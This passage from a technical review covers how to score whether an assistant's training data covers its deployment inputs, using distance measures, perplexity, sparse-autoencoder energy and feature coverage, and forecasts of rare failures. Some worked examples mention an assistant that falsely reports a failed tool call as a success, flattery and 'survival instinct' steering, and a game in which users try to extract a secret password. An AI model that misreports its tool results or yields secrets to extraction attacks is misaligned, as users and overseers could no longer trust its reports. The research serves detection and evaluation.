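The benefit of relative distance also depends on whether the model has been fine-tuned. In the 2021 paper, plain distance separated supported requests from unsupported ones with an AUROC of 0.755 in a pretrained model, while relative distance reached 0.920. After fine-tuning on the supported requests, the two were almost equal, at 0.979 and 0.976. Ren and Fort's team suggest that fine-tuning removes the uninformative directions, so the subtraction has little left to cancel. Relative distance was also steadier during training. On a set of bacterial gene sequences, the AUROC of plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531 as training continued, even though the classifier's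 test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

Relative distance misses inputs that are equally far from both distributions. In the style example, a text at (0, 100) would also score 0, however garbled it was. A developer can catch such inputs by also computing the plain distance, which uses the same reference mean and covariance. Subtraction can also make a weak result worse. When Ren, Luo and colleagues tested a translation model on legal texts, the AUROC was 0.511 with plain distance and 0.389 with relative distance. With relative distance, then, the legal texts tended to look more familiar than ordinary test sentences. They note that these texts shared many words with the training data.

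A developer with a background dataset could instead train a classifier to tell reference vectors from background vectors. Ren, Luo and colleagues also trained one, and it reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. However, it scored news from other publishers about the same as casual dialogue. Relative distance placed the other news between the BBC articles and the dialogue, which is more useful to an operator who wants to accept slightly unfamiliar inputs and reject very unfamiliar ones.

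### Nearest-neighbour distance

Both Mahalanobis scores summarise the reference set by a mean and a covariance, which can hide a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose half of the to-do training data is requests to add items, clustered around (−5, 0), and the other half is requests to delete items, clustered around (5, 0). Each cluster has variance 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no training examples, but an input there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible score. An input at the centre of either cluster scores 0.98, so the detector scores typical requests as farther from the training data than the empty midpoint.

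If the examples have labels, a developer can fit one mean per class and measure the input's distance to the nearest mean, as Podolskiy and colleagues did for dialogue requests. An assistant's training data has no such labels. Darrin and colleagues concluded that a text generator's representations don't form a single cluster. Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of 0.84 in their dialogue tests, higher than every other existing method they tried, so the score can work even when the single-cluster assumption is false.

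Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption by comparing the input with individual examples:

1. Store the representation of every reference example.
2. Compute the distance from the new input to each of them and sort the results.
3. Use the distance to the $k$-th closest example as the score, $r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$.

In the to-do example, the midpoint is 5 units from the centre of each cluster and gets a high score. An input inside a well-filled cluster has neighbours a fraction of a unit away.

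The value of $k$ sets how many similar reference examples an input needs to count as covered. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled or unusual reference example can make everything near it look familiar. With a large $k$, an input can look unfamiliar even when several reference examples resemble it. In the Swahili experiment of Feng and colleagues, adding twenty Swahili conversations was enough for most of the language to count as covered under Mahalanobis distance. Twenty would not be enough with nearest neighbours and $k = 50$, because the 50th neighbour of any Swahili conversation would still be an English one. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose $k = 50$ for a dataset of 50,000 images in ten classes and $k = 200$ for one with 100 classes.

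Distances between raw vectors work poorly if some directions have much more spread than others. Whitening corrects this by rotating the coordinate axes onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, whitening moves (3, 0) to (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) to (0, 3). Ordinary distance from the mean then equals Mahalanobis distance, but a nearest-neighbour score measures distance from the input to individual training examples, so it can still find gaps within the training data.

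Whitening with the wrong covariance can again make the midpoint between two clusters look close to the training data. In the two-cluster example, the overall variance along the first axis is 26, of which 25 comes from the separation between the clusters and 1 from the spread within them. Whitening therefore divides that axis by about 5.1, which leaves the midpoint only 0.98 units from each centre. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each cluster's own mean before computing the covariance. The variance is then 1, and the midpoint stays 5 units away. Without labels, a clustering algorithm must find the groups first. Any form of whitening also again requires either more examples than dimensions or regularisation.

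Sun and colleagues used a simpler correction, dividing each vector by its own length. This makes vectors comparable when they differ mainly in overall size, but it does not equalise the spread across directions.

The evidence does not favour one distance everywhere. Sun and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones also got through. Averaged over five test sets, nearest-neighbour distance let through 29.2% and Mahalanobis distance 37.9%. On pictures of house numbers the order reversed, with 28.0% for nearest neighbours and 9.2% for Mahalanobis. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared the two on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles:

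| Text represented | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The article | 0.884 | 0.804 |
| The model's summary | 0.860 | 0.885 |

Using individual neighbours doesn't solve the problem of tightly packed unfamiliar groups either. In Saghir's test on ironic tweets, a score based on ten neighbours ranked the tweets backwards, as distance from the mean had.

Memory and search time grow with the reference set. Storing 100,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 1.6 gigabytes, and an exact search needs about 410 million multiplications per input, compared with about 17 million for Mahalanobis distance. *ReMaD (2026)* rules out the method for its own purposes because the comparisons can take too much computation on large datasets. In response to this kind of concern, Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of stored items. For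 a fine-tuning set of ordinary size, both exact and approximate search take little computation compared with running the language model.

### Token vectors that cancel out

All three distances start from one vector per input, so they depend on how the developer pools the token vectors. Averaging can dilute the evidence from an unusual token, or even remove it completely, as in a case Hofmann and colleagues constructed. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token of an unfamiliar text looks like a familiar token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

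Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction $w$ and gives each token $z_s$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w^\top z_s)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along $w$. If $w$ is (1, 1), the familiar tokens have dot products with $w$ of 2 and −2, so a large $\beta$ puts almost all the weight on the token near (1, 1). The unfamiliar tokens both have dot products near 0, so their average stays close to (0, 0), now far from the familiar average. With $\beta = 0$ and one direction per dimension, the method equals Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors.

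On the BBC articles, this raised the AUROC from 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance to 0.989. The improvement was much smaller for translation. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar sentences, the share of unfamiliar sentences that also passed fell from 77.1% for the best earlier method to 70.4%. The learned directions also require a training run, whereas fitting a mean and covariance does not.

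### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

Feng and colleagues tuned the model for their coverage score on whole reference conversations, including both the user's and the assistant's messages. The developer doesn't need a covariance matrix or stored vectors, but has to fine-tune a second language model and run it on every input. That takes far more compute than calculating a distance from activations the deployed model already produces.

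Perplexity's main weakness is that it averages over tokens, which can hide a few very unlikely ones. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 195 have probability 0.5 and five, describing a tool error and a false report of success, have probability 0.001. Its perplexity is 2.34, barely above the 2 it would have if every token had probability 0.5. A harmless conversation with slightly unusual wording, in which every token has probability 0.4, has a perplexity of 2.5 and so looks more suspicious. Feng and colleagues saw this kind of dilution when an assistant lied about a failed tool call. Perplexity worked better on flattery, which affects the wording of a whole reply.

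Averaging only the least probable tokens would make the score more sensitive to short anomalies, but also to unusual names, order numbers and misspellings, which are hard to predict even in familiar situations.

Other studies found perplexity weak, but they measured something different. Ren, Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of a summary under the same model that had just written it. The AUROC was 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which means the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of those articles than in its summaries of the BBC articles it was trained on. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same summaries reached 0.944. A model can be confident in a bad answer, and one failure they often saw was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase unrelated to the article.

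Darrin and colleagues likewise scored the probability of a model's own output. This score did worse than Mahalanobis distance on changes of language (0.78 against 0.92), domain (0.73 against 0.78) and dialogue type (0.65 against 0.84). These results are a good reason not to use the deployed model's confidence in its own replies as a coverage score. They are weaker evidence about a separate model that is tuned on the reference set and also reads the user's messages. But its score can also mislead, because predictable text isn't necessarily familiar. A long reply that repeats one sentence has a low perplexity after the first few repetitions, even if the training data contains nothing like it.

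### The SAE energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose a score based on how much work an SAE has to do to describe an activation vector. If the vector is unlike those on which the SAE was trained, the SAE may rebuild it badly, use unusual features, or both. Their energy score adds the two:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

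Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training set. In the sum, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of the SAE's training examples in which that feature is active. A feature active in half of the examples has weight 0, one active in 1% has weight 4.6, and one active in 0.01% has weight 9.2.

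In the toy representation from earlier, a failed tool call activates "tool call" at 3 and "error message" at 2, with a reconstruction error of 0.25. Suppose the median error is also 0.25, and that "tool call" is active in 50% of the SAE's training examples, "success message" in 40% and "error message" in 1%. The failed call then has an energy of 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 4.6 = 10.2. A successful call, which activates "success message" at 2 instead of "error message", has an energy of 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8.

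A feature that is never active in the data used to compute $p_i$ has infinite weight in the formula, so a developer has to set a minimum value for $p_i$. This matters particularly for coverage, because such a feature is a missing feature. A feature active in more than half of the examples has a negative weight, so a strong but very common feature can lower the energy and offset a rare one.

#### The typo experiment

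It is hard to find text unlike anything in a large language model's training data, so Suresh and colleagues built a small model whose training data they controlled. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. The model processed text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text split into tokens. They trained SAEs on the same stories, then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitalisation.

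The number of active features grew almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, a story activated about 30% more features than its clean version. The mean energy was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. A change of style had a similar effect, with a mean of 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between kinds of unfamiliarity, although the list of active features might.

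The appendix tests how well the score separates individual stories. With typos in 80% of words, a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average caught 98.2% of the altered stories and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. That is an extreme amount of damage to a text. The AUROCs show how much harder the task is when only a fifth of the words are misspelled:

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
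|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The energy score did best in both columns, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance was small.

Energy agrees much more with the older scores when a text is plainly unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues emphasise that energy is nearly uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance and entropy, but the correlations they cite, below 0.09 in size for both, come from stories with 20% typos. At 80% typos, the correlation was 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.43 with entropy. Combining scores catches more when they are weakly correlated, so a combination is more likely to help with subtle cases.

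The results did not depend much on the details of the SAE. Retraining it from three random starting points gave nearly identical energy distributions, even though retraining usually changes the individual features. Suresh and colleagues restrict the method to SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, like the one in the first section's formula. They exclude SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token because the number of active features then cannot rise on unfamiliar text.

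#### Which training data the score refers to

Both $s$ and $p_i$ come from the SAE's training data, so the energy score measures distance from that data. This makes no difference in the TinyStories experiment, because the language model and the SAE were trained on the same stories. For larger models, the two training sets usually differ. When Suresh and colleagues moved to Llama 3.1 8B, they used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A low energy then means that an input resembles those conversations, even if Meta's fine-tuning data for Llama contained nothing similar.

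For the to-do assistant, the mismatch could cause errors in both directions. If the public conversations include many software errors, a failed tool call will have a low energy even though the fine-tuning data contains no failed tool calls. If much of the fine-tuning data uses an in-house calendar format that the SAE wasn't trained on, ordinary requests may have a high energy.

Recomputing $s$ and $p_i$ on the fine-tuning set would correct much of this without training a new SAE. It would make "error message" rare again and raise the expected reconstruction error for the calendar format. The dictionary would still come from the public conversations, so a pattern it has no feature for could show up only as reconstruction error. Training an SAE on the fine-tuning set would remove that limitation, but a typical fine-tuning set is small for the purpose. Even for their 25-million-parameter model,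 the authors used 650 million tokens of stories.

Running the SAE also takes more computation than calculating a distance. An encoder that turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features performs about 268 million multiplications per token, roughly 3% of what an 8-billion-parameter model performs. A Mahalanobis distance needs about 17 million for the whole input once the developer has pooled the tokens.

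### What each score needs and misses

The scores that read activations also share a limit: none can recover a difference that feature collapse has removed from the representation.

| Score | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | More reference examples than dimensions, or a regularised covariance | Gaps between clusters, and unfamiliar groups that are tightly packed |
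| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus a broad background dataset in the same format | Inputs that are as strange to the background as to the reference set |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Every reference vector, a choice of $k$, and whitening or length normalisation | Unfamiliar inputs that fall among reference examples, including those near a few freakish ones if $k$ is small |
| Perplexity | A second language model tuned on the reference set | A few odd tokens in a long text, and unfamiliar text that is easy to predict |
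| SAE energy | A suitable SAE, with its median error and feature frequencies | Situations common in the SAE's training data but absent from the fine-tuning set |

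## Measuring the coverage of a whole dataset

A developer who has scored 10,000 deployment conversations can roughly estimate how much traffic the training data leaves uncovered by counting the conversations that score above a threshold. This count doesn't show what to add to the data, and it misses kinds of conversation that aren't among the 10,000. Measures for whole datasets address these problems using distances between representations, lists of sparse features, or counts of how often each kind of input occurs.

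### Covering radius and mean distance

The covering radius is the largest distance from any deployment input to its nearest reference example. It is the smallest radius at which balls around the reference examples contain every deployment input. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it to choose images for people to label from a large unlabelled pool. Their labelled images correspond to the reference set, and their pool corresponds to the deployment inputs.

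They proved that a small radius limits how far a classifier's average loss on the pool can differ from its average loss on the labelled images. If $\delta$ is the covering radius, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\left|\,\text{loss}_{\text{pool}} - \text{loss}_{\text{labelled}}\right| \le \delta\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the size of the pool. The constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how quickly the loss and the true label probabilities can change as an input moves. The theorem assumes that the classifier makes no errors on the labelled images, so the classifier cannot have a large loss on an image very close to one of them.

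In practice, the bound can be too loose to be informative. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) tested it on 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Measured by raw pixels, the closest two images of different digits were 3.78 apart. With ten classes, the bound could fall below the largest possible loss only if the radius was under 0.38. But no two images in the pool were closer than 1.45, so reaching that radius would require labelling every image. A tighter version of the bound removes the factor of ten, but the usual selection method still had to label 89.5% of the pool to reach the required radius.

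The radius was also a poor guide to which selection of images was better, because a few isolated images determine it. Reducing it meant labelling those images, which left most of the pool farther from its nearest labelled image than random selection did. Equilbey got better results by minimising the mean distance to the nearest labelled image, with lower test error than random selection on both image datasets and with every distance measure in the study. The classifiers were small and trained on at most 148 labels, so the results may not carry over to language models. The radius will still be sensitive to isolated points there, because it is a maximum distance. A developer can report the mean distance as the summary and inspect the most distant inputs by hand.

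### The share of deployment inputs with a nearby example

A mean distance of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary inputs are. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced a coverage metric that uses the distances between real images as its scale. It was designed to check whether an image generator produces the full variety of real images. The metric draws a ball around each real image, reaching to that image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and reports the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

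To adapt it, let the deployment inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ take the place of the real images and the reference examples $r_1, \ldots, r_M$ take the place of the generated ones:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_j \|x_i - r_j\| \le \mathrm{NND}_k(x_i)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{NND}_k(x_i)$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other deployment inputs. An input counts as covered if the training data comes at least as close to it as other traffic does.

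Suppose a to-do assistant's representation is a single number and its reference examples, all successful tool calls, lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Six deployment inputs arrive, and the developer sets $k = 1$.

| Deployment input | Position | Distance to nearest reference example | Distance to nearest other deployment input | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful call | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Successful call | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
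| Successful call | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Failed call | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | No |
| Failed call | 10.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Garbled message | −20 | 20 | 20.5 | Yes |

The covering radius is 20, the mean distance is 6.0 and the coverage is 4/6, or 67%. If the developer adds one failed call at 10.2 to the training data, coverage rises to 100% and the mean distance falls to 3.7, but the radius stays at 20 because of the garbled message. Adding the garbled message instead would cut the radius to 7.5 and leave coverage at 67%.

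The garbled message counts as covered, although nothing in the training data resembles it, because it is so far from all other traffic that its ball reaches the reference set. The same thing happens to any rare situation. With $k = 5$, a situation needs at least six examples in the deployment sample before their balls can stay within the group. If the sample contains only three failed calls, their balls must extend to the successful calls, where there is plenty of training data. This metric can find a common kind of traffic that the training data lacks, but single-input distances are safer for finding rare kinds.

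Dataset sizes matter too. If both sets come from the same distribution, an input is uncovered only when its $k$ nearest neighbours in the combined data are all deployment inputs. The expected coverage is therefore

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{N-j}{M+N-j}.$$

When nothing is missing, the expected coverage with $k = 5$ and 10,000 examples in each set is 0.969. With 10,000 deployment inputs, it falls to 0.38 if there are only 1,000 reference examples and rises to almost 1 if there are 100,000. A developer should therefore draw samples of equal size from the two sets and compare the result with 0.969 rather than 1.

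### Feature Activation Coverage

Li and colleagues turn the idea of missing features into a measure for whole datasets, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), and use the list of missing features to write new training examples:

1. Collect anchor data, a sample that represents the target domain. For detecting toxic requests, they used 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpful and adversarial conversations.
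2. Run each example through the model and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and record each feature's highest activation on any token. The feature is active if this value exceeds a threshold, which is 0 by default.
3. Keep the features relevant to the task. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, summarises them and rates their relevance. In a check of the features it chose for toxicity, two human annotators agreed that 84% were relevant.
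4. Find the active features of the training data in the same way. The missing features are the relevant ones found only in the anchor data.
5. For each missing feature, have a language model write candidate texts from the feature's description. Put one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly into a new prompt as examples. Keep only the resulting texts that exceed the threshold.

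For instance, one relevant feature activated on passages about cheating in exams, and the generator wrote a request about how people cheat without getting into trouble.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, one of which has two parts. In the table, "best rival" means whichever of seven other data-generation methods did best with the same number of samples.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Best rival | FAC data | Correlation with FAC |
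|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, AUPRC | 38.97 | 58.83 | 62.60 | 0.95 |
| Predicting which reply people prefer, accuracy | 62.90 | 72.75 | 76.22 | 0.85 |
| Steering flattery, control rate | 16.67 | 21.33 | 40.67 | 0.88 |
| Steering survival instinct, control rate | −2.00 | 23.33 | 40.00 | 0.79 |
| Following instructions, win rate | 1.80 | 11.06 | 21.26 | 0.72 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the share of flagged requests that are toxic, averaged over all levels of recall. About 7% of the test requests were toxic, so random guessing would score about 7. The control rate measures how much adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations changes its answers.

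The rise from 38.97 to 62.60 may overstate what the new data contributed. That result used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights throughout the model. Training only the final classification layer on the FAC data gave 49.12. The paper reports the same baseline and spread for both training methods, so one of the comparisons may reflect a change of training method as well as a change of data. Comparing the result with the best rival is fairer, but the gap between 62.60 and 58.83 is small when each figure varies by about 4 between runs.

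The correlations were probably computed from few points, since each point is a training dataset and the main comparison contains ten. If the correlation of 0.95 comes from those ten, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, and the interval for instruction following is 0.17 to 0.93. The datasets also came from different generation methods, so they may have differed in quality as well as coverage.

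Two other experiments give more direct evidence that covering missing features helps. In the first, Li and colleagues again trained only the final layer, and AUPRC was 45.60 when they generated data for 30% of the missing toxicity features, compared with 49.12 for all of them. Generating more samples for the same features made less difference than covering more features. In the second, they generated data for randomly chosen SAE features, which gave an AUPRC of 50.61, compared with 62.60 for missing features.

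A model fine-tuned on 2,000 FAC samples had a win rate similar to that of a model fine-tuned on 300,000 samples from MAGPIE, a synthetic instruction dataset. Both started from the same base model, but the MAGPIE results come from the MAGPIE paper rather than a new training run. With equal numbers of samples, a model trained on data generated by the MAGPIE method had a win rate of 6.65%, compared with 21.26% for one trained on FAC data. Gains on reasoning were much smaller, at most 1.5 percentage points on mathematics and coding tests. Li and colleagues suggest that features from a single layer may not capture skills that involve many layers, which is a reason for caution with agents that plan over many steps.

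### Testing the definition

Let $F(P)$ be the relevant features active in the anchor data and $F(Q)$ those active in the training data. The paper defines FAC as

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}.$$

The numerator includes features that never occur in the anchor data. Suppose the anchor data activates 100 relevant features and the training data also activates 100, but only 80 are the same. FAC is 100/100 = 1, although 20 features are missing. If the training data activated 150 features, FAC would be 1.5. Counting only the shared features fixes this:

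$$\frac{|F(Q) \cap F(P)|}{|F(P)|} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8.$$

The percentages in the paper match the share of initially missing features that the new samples activated, and they don't obviously fit either formula. The toxicity task began with 214 missing features, and its reported FAC of 81.78% is 175/214. The task of predicting preferred replies began with 312, and its 87.82% is 274/312. This share measures how much of a known gap the new data filled, and it can be high or low regardless of how much of the domain the original data covered. The corrected ratio is the right measure for an existing dataset.

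Even the corrected ratio depends heavily on the activation threshold. For the generated toxicity data, reported coverage was 81.8% at a threshold of 0, 45.8% at 1 and 40.7% at 2. A developer comparing two datasets has to use the same threshold for both.

A feature counts as covered if it activates even once in the training data. For example, one error log pasted into a chat would cover the feature "error message", however little the assistant learned from it. Li and colleagues tried weighting features by how often or how strongly they were active, and AUPRC changed by less than 1 point. But they had generated and filtered their samples to express the chosen features clearly. In ordinary training data, more activations will be incidental, so it makes sense to require several examples per feature.

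The measure doesn't detect missing combinations of features. In the to-do assistant's data, "tool call" might be active in successful calls and "error message" in questions about broken software. Both features would then count as covered, even if no example contained a failed tool call. A developer could also check pairs of features. The 214 features in the toxicity task form 22,791 pairs, which is manageable, but a full dictionary of 65,536 features forms more than two billion.

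The anchor data limits what the method can find. If no anchor conversation contains a failed call, FAC can reach 100% even when the training data has no failed calls. A public dataset may not resemble deployment closely, so recorded traffic is better where privacy rules allow it. The developer should also report how much anchor data they used, because a larger sample activates more features and will usually reveal more gaps.

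### Comparing how often features occur

A feature can be present in the training data and still be much rarer there than in deployment. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare datasets by the share of texts that activate each feature. They run every text through one "reader" model and its SAE, then list the features whose shares differ most between datasets. The reader can be a different model from the one that generated the texts or the one that will be trained on them.

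The method was tested on film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. On real comparisons between chatbots, the method used two to eight times fewer tokens than asking a language model to find the differences. For example, it found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models.

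To measure coverage, a developer would subtract each feature's training frequency from its deployment frequency and sort the features by the difference. Suppose casual language appears in 60% of deployment conversations and 35% of training conversations, while tool errors appear in 2% and 0.01%. Casual language has the larger difference, 25 percentage points against about 2, but it is less than twice as common in deployment as in training, while tool errors are 200 times as common. Sorting by ratio as well would bring tool errors to the top, although ratios are unreliable for features that occur only a few times.

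The feature dictionary can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues used a Goodfire SAE with 65,536 features but found descriptions for only 61,521. They note that Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which may explain the difference. A developer who used this SAE to compare safety data might miss the harmful content that matters for the comparison. The service Jiang and colleagues used also processed at most 2,048 tokens, too few for many agent trajectories.

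### Information outside the sparse features

Even a complete list of features describes only the part of each activation that the SAE reconstructs. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, measures how much evidence about fine-tuning data lies in the rest. It splits each activation vector $x$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the residual $x - \hat{x}$, then trains a separate detector on each to tell whether a document was in the model's fine-tuning data.

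In tests on Pythia, a family of open models made for research, detectors worked less well on the reconstruction than on the original activations. They recovered much of the lost signal from the residual, and worked better on it than on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE. Text length, vocabulary and the size of the vectors did not explain the pattern.

Two datasets can therefore look identical in their SAE features while the model's activations still distinguish documents it trained on from those it did not. The result shows that the residuals, which FAC discards, contain relevant information. It doesn't show that FAC gives wrong answers, because recognising a particular document is a different task from deciding whether a kind of situation is covered. A developer can compute a distance on the residuals separately, or use the SAE energy score, which includes the reconstruction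 error.

### Diversity without a target

Developers often have no deployment traffic before release, so they measure how varied the training data is. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a diversity score called G-Vendi, which compares training examples by how training on each one would change a model.

The loss gradient of an example is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to increase the loss on it, and training moves them the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a small training step on one also improves the model on the other. G-Vendi computes the gradient of every example in a small model, scales it to length 1 and compresses it to 1,024 numbers. For $n$ examples with compressed gradients $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, let $K$ be the matrix with entries $K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j / n$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$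 Then

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is roughly the number of different lessons in the data. Four examples with identical gradients give one eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Four examples with gradients at right angles to each other give four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4. Two pairs of duplicates give a score of 2 if the gradients of one pair are at right angles to those of the other.

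Jung and colleagues fine-tuned more than 300 models on datasets that varied in diversity and size, then tested them on seven unfamiliar benchmarks for mathematics and seven for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance was about 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for inference, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 for the same score computed from text embeddings. Some diverse datasets of 10,000 examples produced better models than less diverse datasets ten times larger. On benchmarks similar to the training data, size mattered more.

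A score based on text embeddings can even rank datasets in the wrong order. The team generated one set of mathematics problems with many reasoning patterns but few topics, and another with many topics but few reasoning patterns. With 10,000 examples each, training on the set with varied reasoning gave 55% of a reference model's performance, compared with 38% for the set with varied topics. G-Vendi was higher for the set with varied reasoning (63 against 52), while the embedding score was slightly higher for the set with varied topics.

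Diversity still doesn't measure coverage. Jung and colleagues designed the score for cases with no explicit target, and it doesn't include a dataset's distance from one. A to-do dataset could include hundreds of kinds of task in dozens of styles and score very high, yet contain no examples of failed calls. Adding poetry and chess problems would probably raise the score further without helping the assistant report errors.

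Tools that search for sparse regions within a dataset have the same limitation. They can find situations that are rare in the training data, but not ones that are absent from it. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* applies such a tool to 2,000 images of digits and finds oddly written 2s and 7s with few similar images. According to the guide, some of the flagged images may just be outliers.

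### Estimating what the sample has not shown

A sample of deployment traffic solves the problem of the missing target, but it is still only a sample. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much future traffic will belong to types that have not appeared in it. The estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the sample and $n_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once.

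Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 conversations into types and finds 120 types with a single conversation each. The estimate is that about 1.2% (120/10,000) of new conversations will be of unseen types, which is about 12,000 a day at a million conversations a day. If the developer removes one conversation from the dataset, the other 9,999 include its type unless it is one of those 120. A new conversation is nearly equivalent to one removed at random, so it has about the same chance of being of an unseen type.

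The estimate is useful after a developer has filled every gap found in the sample. The sample then contains no uncovered types, but up to 1.2% of new traffic may still be uncovered. Some unseen types will already be in the training data, and a developer can allow for this by counting only the single-conversation types that the original training data lacked. If it lacked 40 of the 120, the estimate for traffic that is both unseen and uncovered is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

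The estimate depends on how the developer defines a type. If all failed tool calls count as one type, there may be few types with a single example, but treating each combination of tool, error code and language as a separate type will produce many more and raise the estimate. The types should be narrow enough that an assistant trained on one example could be expected to handle another. Clusters of representations or sets of active features can serve as types, but the developer should choose the rule for assigning types before counting.

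The calculation also assumes that future conversations come from the same distribution as the sample. A new tool, a change in an error format or a launch in another country would break this assumption, and the estimate would not account for the change.

### Forecasting rare failures from common inputs

Good-Turing estimation predicts how much traffic will be unseen, but not how badly the model will handle it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for forecasting the worst failures in deployment. The method gives every evaluation input a risk score, based for example on the probability that the model's reply is harmful, so it can work even if no failure occurs in the evaluation. It then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it.

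Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 to the score, so the forecast for the worst of a million prompts is 12.

Now suppose that one prompt in 5,000 involves a failed tool call and that these prompts score 20. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. The line is then fitted only to the other prompts and still gives 12, while the million deployment prompts include about 200 that score 20. Fitting a better curve to the evaluation scores would not help, because scores on successful calls may contain no information about failed ones.

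The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each one by the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

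To fix this, they fine-tune the model until its risk scores follow the line more closely. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords held out from training. However, the training data included the rare adversarial prompts, and they tested the held-out passwords only with the kinds of attack used in training. A developer who does not know that failed calls exist cannot include them in the training data.

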